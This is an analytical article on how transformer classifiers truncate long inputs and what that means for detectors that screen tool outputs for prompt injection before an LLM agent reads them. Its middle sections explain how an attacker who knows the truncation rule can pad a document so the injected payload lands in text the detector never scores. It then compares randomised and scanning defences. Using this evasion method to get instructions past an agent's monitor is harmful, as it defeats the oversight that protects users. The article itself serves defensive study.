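# Head, tail and middle truncation in transformer classifiers, and its effect on detecting adversarial text

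## How a fixed-length classifier reads text and what it drops

A text classifier assigns a label or a score to a piece of text, such as the probability that an email is spam. Many current classifiers use a small form of the transformer, the neural-network design that also underlies chatbots. This form, called an encoder, reads its whole input at once and outputs only the score. Encoders have a maximum input length, often 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. Software truncates longer documents before they reach the encoder, and someone has to decide which part to keep. That decision is different when the classifier screens text for attacks, because the attacker may also have chosen where in the document to put the attack.

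### Tokens, attention and the price of length

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder then turns each token into a vector of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google encoder of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. English prose averages about 1.3 tokens per word in the test corpus used in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026). Code, tables and other languages need more tokens for the same amount of text.

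Tokens then exchange information through self-attention, the operation on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer. From each token's vector the layer computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token in the input, divides by the square root of the key length d_k, and converts the results into weights that add up to one (the softmax function). The token's new vector is the sum of all the values under those weights. For the whole input at once:

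Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The matrix QKᵀ has an entry for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the input length. An input of 512 tokens produces 262,144 entries and an input of 2,000 tokens produces 4 million, about fifteen times as many for just under four times the text. Computing the queries, keys and values adds work that grows only in proportion to length. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the total as O(n²d + nd²_model), where n is the number of tokens, d the size of the attention vectors and d_model the size of the token vectors. If the two sizes are equal, the terms match when n reaches that size, ignoring constants. The smaller version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers, so the quadratic term is the smaller of the two at 512 tokens and the larger at 2,000.

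Attention probably can't be computed in less than quadratic time. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that this limit holds, even for an approximate answer, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Memory use can be reduced, however. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, reordered the computation so that memory no longer grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, they cut attention's memory overhead 59-fold when running a trained model. They note that memory is often the first resource to run out on modern chips, so the saving was useful, but it came three years after BERT.

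### Where 512 comes from

Attention by itself gives each pair of tokens the same weight even if the tokens are shuffled, so a transformer needs a separate source of position information. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors, partly because they hoped it would extend to inputs longer than any in training. Devlin and colleagues instead had BERT learn a separate vector for each position.

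A model with learned position vectors has them only for the positions covered in training. Because long sequences are "disproportionately expensive", Devlin and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 128-token sequences for 90% of the steps and used 512-token sequences only for the last 10%, to learn the remaining position vectors. They didn't train on longer sequences, so BERT has no vector for a 513th token, and models built on BERT inherited this limit.

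Two of the 512 places go to special tokens, a classification token at the front and a separator at the end, which leaves the 510 text tokens that Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, worked with. The classification token matters a good deal here. After the last layer, its vector h stands for the entire input, and the classifier computes the probability of each label c from that vector alone:

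p(c | h) = softmax(Wh)

W is a matrix learned for the task. Attention gives h information from every token in the sequence, but none from tokens that truncation removed.

The token budget, or the number of text tokens that fit, can be well below 510. Khan and T studied Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and fits the question, the answer options and the text into the same 512 tokens. Their five questions each took up 26 to 67 tokens, which left 444 to 485 for the text. A question with long option descriptions can reduce the budget to 319.

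### A hard limit and a configured one

Newer encoders accept longer inputs. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) argued that practitioners were still limited to 512-token models, often the original BERT, and introduced ModernBERT as a replacement. Instead of a table of learned positions, ModernBERT uses rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. The team trained it on 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, then on another 300 billion with the length extended to 8,192. To reduce computation, two out of three layers let a token attend only within a 128-token neighbourhood, while every third layer compares all pairs of tokens.

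Laya runs on the large version of ModernBERT, but its released English version reads only 512 tokens. A configuration file sets that limit, and a user can override it for a single call, so Khan and T treat it as a choice made at release. *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis* (2025) describes a ModernBERT malware classifier whose developers raised the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens. Training then took more memory but no noticeable extra time.

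Larger increases in the token limit slow the classifier on long inputs. Khan and T timed Laya on a shared graphics processor, using batches of eight inputs that filled the window. Batches took 206 milliseconds at 512 tokens and 2,971 at 4,096, about fourteen times as long for eight times the length. Short inputs ran no slower under the higher limit. Raising the limit does not ensure that a classifier trained on short texts will read long ones well.

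### Four ways to cut 2,000 tokens

With a budget of 510 tokens, any truncation rule that fills the budget keeps 25.5% of a 2,000-token document and drops the other 1,490 tokens. The rules differ in which tokens they drop.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 1–510 | 511–2,000 |
| Tail-only | 1,491–2,000 | 1–1,490 |
| Head-plus-tail (128 + 382) | 1–128 and 1,619–2,000 | 129–1,618 |
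| Middle-only | 746–1,255 | 1–745 and 1,256–2,000 |

Head-only, tail-only and the 128 + 382 split come from Sun and colleagues, who reasoned that an article's key information is usually at its beginning and end. They chose the split empirically, and the method doesn't require it. An even split would keep tokens 1–255 and 1,746–2,000. They did not try middle-only truncation.

"Middle truncation" usually means removing the middle of the text, which makes it another name for head-plus-tail. Some readers may take it to mean keeping the middle, which is the opposite rule. In the table, the two rules keep no tokens in common.

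Head-plus-tail truncation also joins two passages that were separate in the original text. The encoder numbers positions in the sequence it receives, so token 1,619 directly follows token 128 unless the developer inserts a marker between them. A sentence that continues past token 128 loses everything after that token. Tail-only truncation causes a milder problem, since it puts token 1,491 in the position where a document normally opens.

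### What the software does by default

Most developers rely on a library to truncate text, and the common libraries cut on the right by default, which is head-only truncation. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* gives "right" as the default direction once a developer has switched truncation on. The library's source code, as printed in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, offers only left and right, with a default maximum length of 512. PyTorch documents a truncation function with the same two choices and the same default. Developers who want head-plus-tail or middle-only truncation have to build it from these functions in their own code.

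Truncation is off by default in Hugging Face's main transformers library, according to the company's *Padding and truncation*. If a developer turns it on without giving a length, the library uses the maximum stored with the model. If no maximum was stored, the library uses a placeholder of 10³⁰ tokens, so truncation has no effect.

Users do not always know which truncation rule their tokenizer applies. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Truncation strategy for long text documents*, eirikdahlen described a master's thesis project with BERT in which each document was one person's tweets strung together, averaging 28,000 tokens. He asked whether the tokenizer would keep the first 512 tokens or the 512 most important ones, and was told that it drops everything past the limit. His classifier was therefore receiving under 2% of the average document.

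The classifier's confidence score doesn't show that text was lost, either. Khan and T built 1,800-token documents with one decisive passage at a known place and compared Laya's confidence when the passage fell inside the window with its confidence when truncation had removed it. The average probability of the top answer was 0.57 in both cases. Laya's software sets a flag when it shortens a text, but it raises no warning, and the flag is the same whether or not the decisive passage was removed. The test used synthetic documents and a single model, but the explanation is general. The encoder receives only the shortened text, with no sign that it was once longer, and scores it like any other document.

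### Detectors that screen text for a larger model

One use of small classifiers is to guard large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and AI agents. An LLM receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the application developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will later read for someone else, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model past its own safety restrictions, and the same text can be both a jailbreak and an injection. The payload is the adversarial span that a detector is supposed to find, and the host text is the harmless text around it.

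Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the usual arrangement for agents, which are LLMs that call tools such as email search or a calendar lookup. A detector scores each tool's output before the agent sees it. If the score passes a threshold, the system drops the output or stops the task and asks a human; otherwise the whole output goes into the agent's context. Developers like detectors because they can add them without changing the agent or the model. Most of the fifteen detectors Liu compared have between 68 million and 600 million parameters, far fewer than the models they protect, and they ran with input limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The attacker controls only part of a tool's output, such as a product review or a single table cell, with other text on either side.

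A head-only detector with a budget of 510 tokens scores only tokens 1–510 of the 2,000-token document, about a quarter of it. If the score is low, the agent receives all 2,000 tokens, including 1,490 that no detector has scored. A payload among those 1,490 cannot raise the score, however crude it is, so neither a lower threshold nor a better-trained detector would catch it under the same truncation rule and budget.

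*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, distinguishes evasion from a successful attack. An input that passes the classifier has evaded it, but the larger model may still ignore the instructions in that input. Detection figures therefore measure how often the classifier works, not how often an agent comes to harm.

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The false-positive rate is so important because harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service screens 100,000 tool outputs a day and 100 of them contain attacks. The service would catch at most 100 attacks, while a false-positive rate of 10% would produce 9,990 false alarms and a rate of 1% would still produce 999.

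False alarms also add up over a task, since an agent calls several tools and one flagged output can stop the work. Liu replayed 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking work. The tasks averaged about 3.5 tool outputs each. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, Wolf Defender, flagged 0.9% of the outputs and would have stopped 3.1% of the tasks. The detector PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a one-line message confirming a password change.

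Liu therefore reports the share of attacks each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. A detector cannot score well on this measure by flagging everything. The results still favour the detectors, because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for scoring, which no real deployment can do, and used attacks that were fixed in advance. An attacker could adapt to a particular detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

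## What each rule can see when position is natural, random or chosen

Coverage is the probability that the whole payload falls inside the text the classifier reads. It depends on the truncation rule, the lengths involved and whether the payload's position is natural, random or chosen. The coverage figures below were calculated by counting positions and do not come from experiments or published sources.

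### Counting positions

Suppose an input has N tokens, the budget is B tokens and the payload is an unbroken run of m tokens. The payload can start at any of N − m + 1 places. If a rule keeps one unbroken piece of B tokens, the piece contains the whole payload for B − m + 1 of those starts, since a payload that starts any later in the piece runs over its edge. When every start is equally likely:

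coverage = (B − m + 1) / (N − m + 1)

For the 2,000-token document and 510-token budget used earlier, a 40-token payload is kept whole from 471 of 1,961 possible starts, or 24.0%. The formula does not depend on where the kept piece is located, so head-only, tail-only and middle-only truncation all have the same coverage.

Head-plus-tail does slightly worse because it keeps two pieces, and each piece loses 39 starts at its inner or outer edge. The first 128 tokens contain the payload for 89 starts and the last 382 tokens for 343. Together that is 432 starts, or 22.0%. With k pieces, each at least as long as the payload, the formula becomes:

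coverage = (B − k(m − 1)) / (N − m + 1)

An even split of 255 and 255 also covers 432 starts, so the proportions don't matter for a payload this short. They start to matter when the payload is longer than one of the pieces, because that piece can never contain it. With a payload of 200 tokens, each of the three one-piece rules covers 17.3% of starts. The 128 + 382 split covers 10.2%, all of it in the tail, and the even split covers 6.2%.

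If payloads appeared at random positions, a developer would have no reason to prefer one region over another, apart from a small penalty for making a second cut. Any larger advantage must come from where payloads tend to appear.

### When payloads favour one part of the text

In an invented case, 60% of payloads occupy the last 40 tokens, 10% occupy the first 40, and the other 30% land uniformly at random. Tail-only truncation catches all the payloads at the end and 24.0% of the scattered ones, for a total of 67.2%. Head-plus-tail truncation also catches the payloads at the start, and its total is 76.6%.

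In a second hypothetical case, the payload lies within the central 1,000 tokens and is equally likely to start at any position where it fits. The input could be a web page with menus and legal text at the top and bottom.

| Rule | Uniform over the input | Mostly at the end | Uniform over the central 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 24.0% | 17.2% | 0% |
| Tail-only | 24.0% | 67.2% | 0% |
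| Head-plus-tail (128 + 382) | 22.0% | 76.6% | 0% |
| Middle-only | 24.0% | 7.2% | 49.0% |

The ranking reverses completely between the last two columns, but neither column is evidence about real attacks. Swapping the start and end in the first case would swap the head-only and tail-only figures and leave the others unchanged.

Head-plus-tail truncation protects against choosing the wrong end, with little downside, when a developer expects payloads near the ends of the text but isn't sure which end. In the first case, it would narrowly beat tail-only even if just 1% of payloads were at the very start and 69% were at the very end. It doesn't help if payloads are in the body of the text.

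### When the opponent knows the rule

These averages assume that the placement stays the same under every truncation rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can change the placement in response. Cryptographers usually assume that the opponent knows everything about a system except its secret key (Kerckhoffs's principle). A similar assumption is reasonable here because the common libraries publish their defaults, and anyone can download an open detector and test it.

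When an attacker chooses the position, the relevant figure is coverage at the worst position, and for any fixed rule it drops to zero almost as soon as the input exceeds the budget. At 511 tokens, the attacker can get one token of the payload cut off, which may not help much. At 550 tokens, head-only truncation drops the last 40, which is enough to remove the entire payload. Tail-only and head-plus-tail truncation also drop one block of 40 tokens at that length, so they have the same threshold. Middle-only truncation splits the dropped tokens between the two ends. Either dropped block can hold the payload from 590 tokens, and the block that gets the odd token can hold it at 589.

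In a 2,000-token document, head-plus-tail truncation leaves an unread gap of 1,490 tokens in the middle, where an attacker can hide text. Under middle-only truncation, the attacker can hide it at the very beginning.

Moving the payload to text the detector doesn't read could make the attack less effective, if the larger model ignored instructions there. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, a benchmark of injected text in papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads, found that attacks stayed effective at the beginning, middle and end of long documents. Their default target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, so the result may not apply to every system. But a developer probably shouldn't rely on position alone to stop a payload from working.

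### Choosing the region at random

If an attacker can predict a fixed region, the detector could instead draw one at random for each input. The attacker may know the probabilities but must place the payload without knowing the draw. This is a zero-sum game in which the defender tries to maximise the chance that the region contains the payload and the attacker tries to minimise it.

The obvious method, choosing every window with equal probability, rarely covers the first or last tokens of a text. A 2,000-token text has 1,491 unbroken windows of 510 tokens, and only one of them contains the first token. A payload that begins there therefore has a 1 in 1,491 chance of being read in full, as does one that ends at the last token.

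A better method uses only five windows, starting at tokens 1, 373, 746, 1,118 and 1,491. They overlap enough that any 40-token payload fits entirely inside at least one of them. If the detector picks one of the five with equal probability, the chance that its window contains the whole payload is at least 1/5, wherever the payload is.

No other way of choosing a single unbroken window can guarantee coverage above 1/5. The attacker can pick uniformly at random among payload starts 1, 472, 943, 1,414 and 1,885. These are 471 tokens apart, and a 510-token window can contain the whole payload for only 471 consecutive starts, so no window covers two of them. Any window therefore covers the payload with probability at most 1/5. The defender can also guarantee 1/5, so that is the value of the game.

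*Fractional and Circular Separation Dimension of Graphs* (Loeb and West, 2016) gives the general result behind this argument. One player picks a set, the other picks a point, and the first wins if the set contains the point. The value of the game is one divided by the fractional covering number, which is roughly the number of sets needed to cover every point once, averaged over repeated coverings. For unbroken windows on this document, the fractional covering number is 5.

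The ends of the document cause part of the loss. Each window covers 471 of the 1,961 possible payload starts, so covering them all would take 4.16 windows, which the detector has to round up to five. It can avoid the rounding by letting the window wrap. The detector draws a starting token uniformly from all 2,000, reads 510 tokens, and continues from the beginning of the document if it reaches the end. Every payload then lies inside the window for exactly 471 of the 2,000 draws, so coverage is 23.6% at every position. About a quarter of the draws wrap around, which amounts to head-plus-tail truncation with a random split.

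Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, wrapped windows around the edges of images in the same way, but for the opposite purpose. They want most windows to miss the small patch that an attacker alters, so that the unaffected windows can outvote the others.

Wrapping comes close to the best any rule can do with 510 tokens. If the attacker picks uniformly among all 1,961 starts, any choice of 510 tokens contains at most 471 of the possible payloads, whether the tokens form one piece or many. So no rule, random or fixed, can guarantee more than a 24.0% chance of containing the payload.

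Wrapping helps most when an input is only slightly longer than the token budget. At 600 tokens, an unbroken window can guarantee at most 50%, because covering the whole input takes two windows, while a wrapped window guarantees 78.5%. At 20,000 tokens, the guarantees are 2.3% for the unbroken window and 2.4% for the wrapped one.

Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter (2025), in *Alignment Games*, found a similar pattern in a related game where a hider and a searcher each choose an interval and the payoff depends on how badly the two intervals match. On a circle, with fixed lengths, both players do best by starting their intervals at a uniformly random point. On a line, with equal lengths, one player randomizes over a smallest set of intervals that covers the line, and the other over a largest set that fits without overlapping. The difference between the line and the circle disappears as the intervals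 get shorter.

Randomisation gives the detector a small chance of reading the whole payload, where before it had none. It would still miss at least part of the payload in 76.4% of cases, however good the classifier. An attacker who can resubmit the same text, with a fresh random draw each time, would need about 1.3 attempts on average to get it past the detector. Randomisation is more useful against an attacker who must avoid being detected even once. If the attacker plants one payload in each of ten documents, the chance that the detector fully reads at least one is about 93%.

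### Reading every window

If the detector runs on all five of the same windows, it covers the whole document. It scores each window separately and takes the highest score, so one suspicious window is enough to flag the input. Five passes take about five times as much compute as one, but they need fewer attention comparisons than a single 2,000-token pass, about 1.3 million instead of 4 million.

The windows must overlap by at least m − 1 tokens to ensure that one of them contains the whole payload. Cutting the document into separate 510-token segments splits the payload at 117 of the 1,961 starts, or 6.0%. Most detectors in Liu's comparison truncated long inputs, but Sheltron uses 1,024-token windows that advance 768 tokens at a time. Their 256-token overlap is enough for any payload of up to 257 tokens.

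Complete coverage brings more false alarms, because a harmless document now has several chances to be flagged. If each window has a false-positive rate p and the windows err independently, the rate for a document with K windows is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each window has a 1% false-positive rate, an input that needs five windows has a 4.9% rate. The service in the earlier example, with 100,000 outputs a day, would get about 4,900 false alarms instead of 999 if every output needed five windows. A 20,000-token input needs 43 windows, which raises its false-positive rate to 35%.

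*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and applies it to much smaller windows. Its detector, DeFuse, looks for injected instructions that take effect only when triggered, and it reads 15 words at a time in steps of five. A 2,000-word document with a payload contains 402 such windows, so a 1% false-positive rate per window would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length.

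DeFuse's measured false alarms fit the formula well, even though neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words, which makes the independence assumption look doubtful. At a fixed threshold, DeFuse flagged 30.6% of harmless 100-word texts (18 windows), 85.6% of 500-word texts (98 windows) and 98.4% of 1,000-word texts (198 windows). A constant false-alarm rate of 2% per window predicts 30.5%, 86.2% and 98.2%. All the texts came from one collection of emails. Other text could behave differently, especially where a long document repeats a harmless phrase that sets off the detector.

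To keep the rate for the whole document at a target α, the detector needs a stricter threshold for each window. Under independence the allowed rate per window is:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/K)

For a 1% target, the per-window rate is 0.20% with five windows and about 0.023% with 43. Dependence between windows makes little practical difference to this setting, because dividing 1% by 43 gives almost the same rate and keeps the total at or below 1% however the windows are related.

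A rate that low is also difficult to measure. A developer would expect only ten false alarms in about 43,000 harmless windows, so a threshold set from a few thousand examples would be mostly guesswork.

Stricter thresholds also miss more attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) introduced a benchmark and a detector of the same name. The largest version of the detector, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. A version built on an encoder with 184 million parameters caught 43.2% at 1% and 31.5% at 0.1%, and had no usable threshold at 0.05%.

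In a rough comparison at the same overall false-positive rate of 1%, scanning catches far more payloads than sampling with either detector, even though it needs a stricter threshold for each window. On the 2,000-token document, one random wrapped window with the large detector would catch about 22% of payloads (94.8% of the 23.6% it reads). Scanning all five windows allows a false-positive rate of 0.20% per window, so it should catch at least the 65.3% measured at the stricter rate of 0.1%. With the small detector, sampling would catch about 10% and scanning at least 31.5%.

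At 20,000 tokens the result depends more on the detector. The large detector would need a stricter threshold than any *PromptShield* tested, but even a fraction of 47.5% would be far above the 2% that a single random window could catch. The small detector might catch nothing. These estimates apply detection rates for whole inputs to individual windows, so they show the size of the trade-off but don't forecast how a particular system would perform.

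### How much control the attacker has

Whether to plan for the average position or the worst one depends on who controls the text around the payload.

Some attackers write the whole input, such as a chatbot user or a job applicant submitting a résumé. They can choose the document's length as well as the payload's position. If the document is short enough to fit in the window, they can add harmless text until the payload falls outside it. The worst-position figures therefore apply in full, and no fixed truncation rule can guarantee that the classifier reads the payload.

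Other attackers control one slot in a larger document, such as a product review on a shopping page or one message in an email thread. The site or the other people in the thread determine what comes before and after it. The detector's coverage then depends on where the slot falls and how much the attacker is allowed to write in it.

Suppose reviews start at token 301 of a page and head-only truncation cuts the text after token 510. If the site limits reviews to 150 tokens, truncation keeps the entire slot, and worst-case coverage is 100%. If the site allows 600 tokens, the slot runs to token 900, and an attacker can put the payload after the cut, so worst-case coverage is zero again.

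A developer who knows where the slot is can do better than any general truncation rule by passing only the text in that slot to the classifier. A 200-token review, for example, would then need no truncation. This works only if the application keeps track of who wrote which part, and an attacker may still be able to choose between several slots or sites.

Sometimes the attacker has no control over the payload's final position. Someone may copy a passage into a longer document without noticing the payload, or a search system may cut a page into chunks and rearrange them. If the process that moves the text does not depend on the detector's truncation rule, average coverage is the right measure. Calculating that average requires some knowledge of the process, and uniform placement is only a convenient starting assumption.

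Researchers who build test sets also fix the position, often at one end. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how reliable detectors' confidence scores are, put every injected instruction at the end of its host document and left other positions to future work. The simplest attack in *PromptShield* also goes at the end of the data. A tail-only detector would have full coverage on tests like these, even if an attacker could evade it by moving the payload.

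Other defences have to make the same distinction. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) separates adversarial text added at the end of a prompt from a block inserted anywhere and from tokens scattered throughout. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes possible adversarial passages and runs a safety filter on what remains. For a 2,000-token prompt and a passage of up to 40 tokens, the filter has to check about 40 shortened versions if the passage is at the end and about 80,000 if it can be anywhere.

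### Where the count can mislead

Coverage treats a payload as unseen if truncation removes even one of its tokens, though a detector may well recognise the other 39 tokens of a 40-token payload. Levine and Feizi counted every window that touches the patch in the one-dimensional version of their problem. By the same count, a wrapped 510-token window touches a 40-token payload in 549 of 2,000 draws, or 27.5%, and contains all of it in 23.6%. With uniform placement, head-only truncation leaves at least one payload token in view for 26.0% of starts and middle-only for 28.0%. Partial views could therefore add at most two to four percentage points in this example, and more for longer payloads. Planted-text experiments measure how much of that a classifier can use.

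Payloads in several places don't fit the formula either. If an attacker plants two complete copies at independent random positions, the chance that head-only truncation reads at least one rises from 24.0% to 42.3%. An attacker who knows the rule can put both copies in the gap. A payload divided into parts is harder to detect, even with a window scan, because each window may contain too little of it to look suspicious. As of 2023, *Certifying LLM Safety* reported no known attack that scattered its tokens this way.

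Coverage's largest omission is the detector's accuracy, since a classifier can read a whole payload and still give it a low score. In *Confidently Wrong*, the longest test document with an injected instruction had 206 tokens and the detectors could read 512, so truncation removed nothing, but the detectors still passed attacks with high confidence. If a classifier recognises half of the payloads it reads, it catches 12% of all payloads under head-only truncation with uniform placement, rather than 24%, ignoring partly visible payloads and false alarms on the host text. The recognition rate may also vary with position, because harmless text around a visible payload can lower the score.

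## Experiments on ordinary long documents

Counting positions does not show where the useful text in real documents tends to be, so researchers have investigated this by training a classifier under each truncation rule and comparing the results on reviews, news and other documents not written to evade a classifier. The common advice to keep both ends and drop the middle comes from one of these experiments.

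### The origin of the 128 + 382 split

Sun and colleagues compared truncation rules on two collections. IMDb contains English film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative. The reviews average 292 tokens, and 12.69% of them exceed BERT's limit of 512. Sogou contains Chinese news articles on six topics, such as sports and business. These articles average 737 tokens, and 46.23% exceed the limit. For each rule, the team fine-tuned BERT (continued its training on labelled examples of the task) and measured the error rate on 25,000 test reviews and 6,000 test articles.

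They also tried three "hierarchical" methods that read the whole document. These methods cut the text into pieces of 510 tokens, run BERT on each piece, and merge the pieces' classification vectors into one vector before computing a label, whereas a window scan combines only the scores. The three methods merge the vectors by averaging them, taking the largest value in each coordinate, or summing them with learned attention weights.

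| Method | IMDb error | Sogou error |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Tail-only | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| Head-plus-tail (128 + 382) | 5.42% | 2.43% |
| Hierarchical, average | 5.89% | 2.83% |
| Hierarchical, maximum | 5.71% | 2.47% |
| Hierarchical, attention | 5.49% | 2.65% |

Head-plus-tail had the lowest error on both collections, so the team used it for the rest of their experiments. The hierarchical methods did no better, even though they processed the whole document, using several passes for a long one. Averaging did worst on IMDb, possibly because it gives every piece the same weight. If a review has four pieces and only one contains the verdict, that piece contributes just a quarter of the final vector.

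### Whether the gaps exceed noise

The IMDb differences are too small to rank the three truncation rules. Head-plus-tail made about 52 fewer errors than head-only on 25,000 reviews. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, the standard error of that difference would be about 53, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large.

Sun and colleagues reported one result per method, with no repeated runs, but another of their experiments roughly shows how much the training settings affect the error. They kept head-plus-tail truncation and tried eight combinations of learning rate and layer-by-layer decay. The IMDb error ranged from 5.40% to 5.65%, a range that includes the results of all three truncation methods.

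On Sogou, the percentages correspond to 146 errors for head-plus-tail, 155 for head-only and 190 for tail-only. A difference of nine articles in 6,000 is a weak reason to prefer head-plus-tail to head-only. Tail-only made 44 more errors than head-plus-tail, a difference of at least 2.4 standard errors. This is stronger evidence, but each rule was trained only once, so chance could still have played a part. The team also chose the best method by its test error, which favours whichever method happened to do well on those documents.

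The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence against reading only the end of a news article, but little evidence that keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens is better than keeping only the start.

### Studies in which head-only won

Mutasodirin and Prasojo (2024), in *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT*, ran a more demanding comparison on Indonesian news. They selected 13,448 articles of 210 to 460 tokens and cut each one to 70 tokens, so every article lost text and pieces from the start, middle and end could not overlap. The average article had 323 tokens, so the classifier read about 22% of it, close to the share of a 2,000-token document that fits in 510 tokens. The classifier, an Indonesian version of DistilBERT (a smaller model derived from BERT), assigned each article to one of six topics.

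Mutasodirin and Prasojo tested seven truncation rules, and every rule that kept some of the start of the text was more accurate than every rule that kept none of it. Keeping only the head gave an accuracy of 91.93%, compared with 92.35% for a classifier that read the full text. Keeping 35 tokens from each end gave 91.88%. Keeping only the middle gave 89.73%, and keeping only the tail gave 89.86%.

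The ranking of the top two methods is much less certain. The study's main measure was macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each topic and weights all topics equally. Head-only scored 0.7780 and head-plus-tail 0.7759. One of the six topics had only 78 articles, with 12 to 15 in each test set, but accounted for a sixth of the score. Classifying a few of those articles differently could easily reverse a difference of 0.002. The team averaged five repetitions over five different splits of the data, which reduces the noise, but did not run a significance test.

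The ranking was the same for job advertisements. Rony and Patman (2025), in *Standard Occupation Classifier*, trained BERT to assign occupation codes to British advertisements, 28.8% of which exceeded 512 tokens. Head-only truncation got 49.6% of the codes right, a mixture of 384 tokens from the start and 128 from the end got 48.7%, and tail-only got 47.1%. With head-only, the model classified only 19 more of the 1,930 test advertisements correctly than with the mixture. Rony and Patman had expected the mixture to work best, because employers often put their requirements last.

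Choosing between head-only and tail-only truncation made little difference on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. *PTM4Tag+* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained eight models to suggest tags for questions, using over 10 million posts for training and the 100,000 most recent posts for testing. Head-only scored at least as high as tail-only on every measure for every model, but for seven of the eight models the difference never exceeded 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Truncation could do little damage because each model encoded the title, description and code separately, so a long description could not push the title out of the input.

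The exception was RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a revised training procedure. Its F1 score for the top suggested tag fell from 0.843 with head-only truncation to 0.818 with tail-only. He et al. suggest that RoBERTa may rely more on the start of the text. The model's design seems unlikely to be the cause, because CodeBERT has the same architecture and started training from RoBERTa's weights, yet its score changed by only 0.001. A poor training run is a simpler explanation.

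Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2024), in *Team Unibuc*, worked on distinguishing machine-written text from human writing, a task closer to security. They tried head-only, tail-only, head-plus-tail and hierarchical methods and reported that head-only worked best, but gave no figures for the comparison. In their main tasks, each text came either from a person or from a model, so any long passage should have contained some evidence of its origin.

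The table below shows how many percentage points each rule scored below the best rule listed. The Stack Overflow row uses the F1 score for the top tag from CodeT5, the best of the eight models. The other rows use accuracy.

| Documents | Study | Head-only | Tail-only | Head-plus-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sun and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.02 | best |
| Chinese news | Sun and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.74 | best |
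| Indonesian news | Mutasodirin and Prasojo | best | 2.07 | 0.05 |
| Job advertisements | Rony and Patman | best | 2.54 | 0.99 |
| Stack Overflow posts | He and colleagues | best | 0.1 | not tested |

Head-plus-tail truncation was within one point of the best method in all four comparisons that included it, so it is a reasonable default for a developer who has no labelled data to test on. But head-only truncation was just as safe on these documents, and the libraries already provide it.

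### Why the position of the useful text is predictable

Writers follow conventions about where to put important information. A news article normally opens with its main facts, while a film review may spend several paragraphs on the plot before giving a verdict. Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier's weights to whatever features of the retained text predict the label, so the classifier comes to depend on these conventions.

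Mutasodirin and Prasojo could check this explanation because people had already marked the most important sentences in each article in their dataset. The first 70 tokens overlapped with those sentences in 96.6% of articles, the middle 70 in 35.0%, and the last 70 in 10.4%.

Accuracy changed far less than these figures might suggest. Tail-only truncation usually removed all the key sentences, but the classifier still identified the topic in nearly 90% of articles. An article about football probably mentions players and matches throughout, so almost any passage shows that it is about sport. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) tested Longformer, an encoder for long inputs, on long policy documents. It found no significant difference between limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, which it explains in a similar way.

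Truncation therefore harms topic classification less than it harms tasks where the label depends on one short passage. For search engines, the survey *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) notes that reading only the first 512 tokens does little harm for many kinds of document, but fails when a user needs specific information from a later section.

*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) compared several ways of choosing 512 tokens and found that none was best for every kind of document. The first 512 worked well on hospital records and on a collection of partisan news, but did much worse than 512 random tokens on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Court cases don't put everything important first, and random selection may have done better because it takes something from every part of a case.

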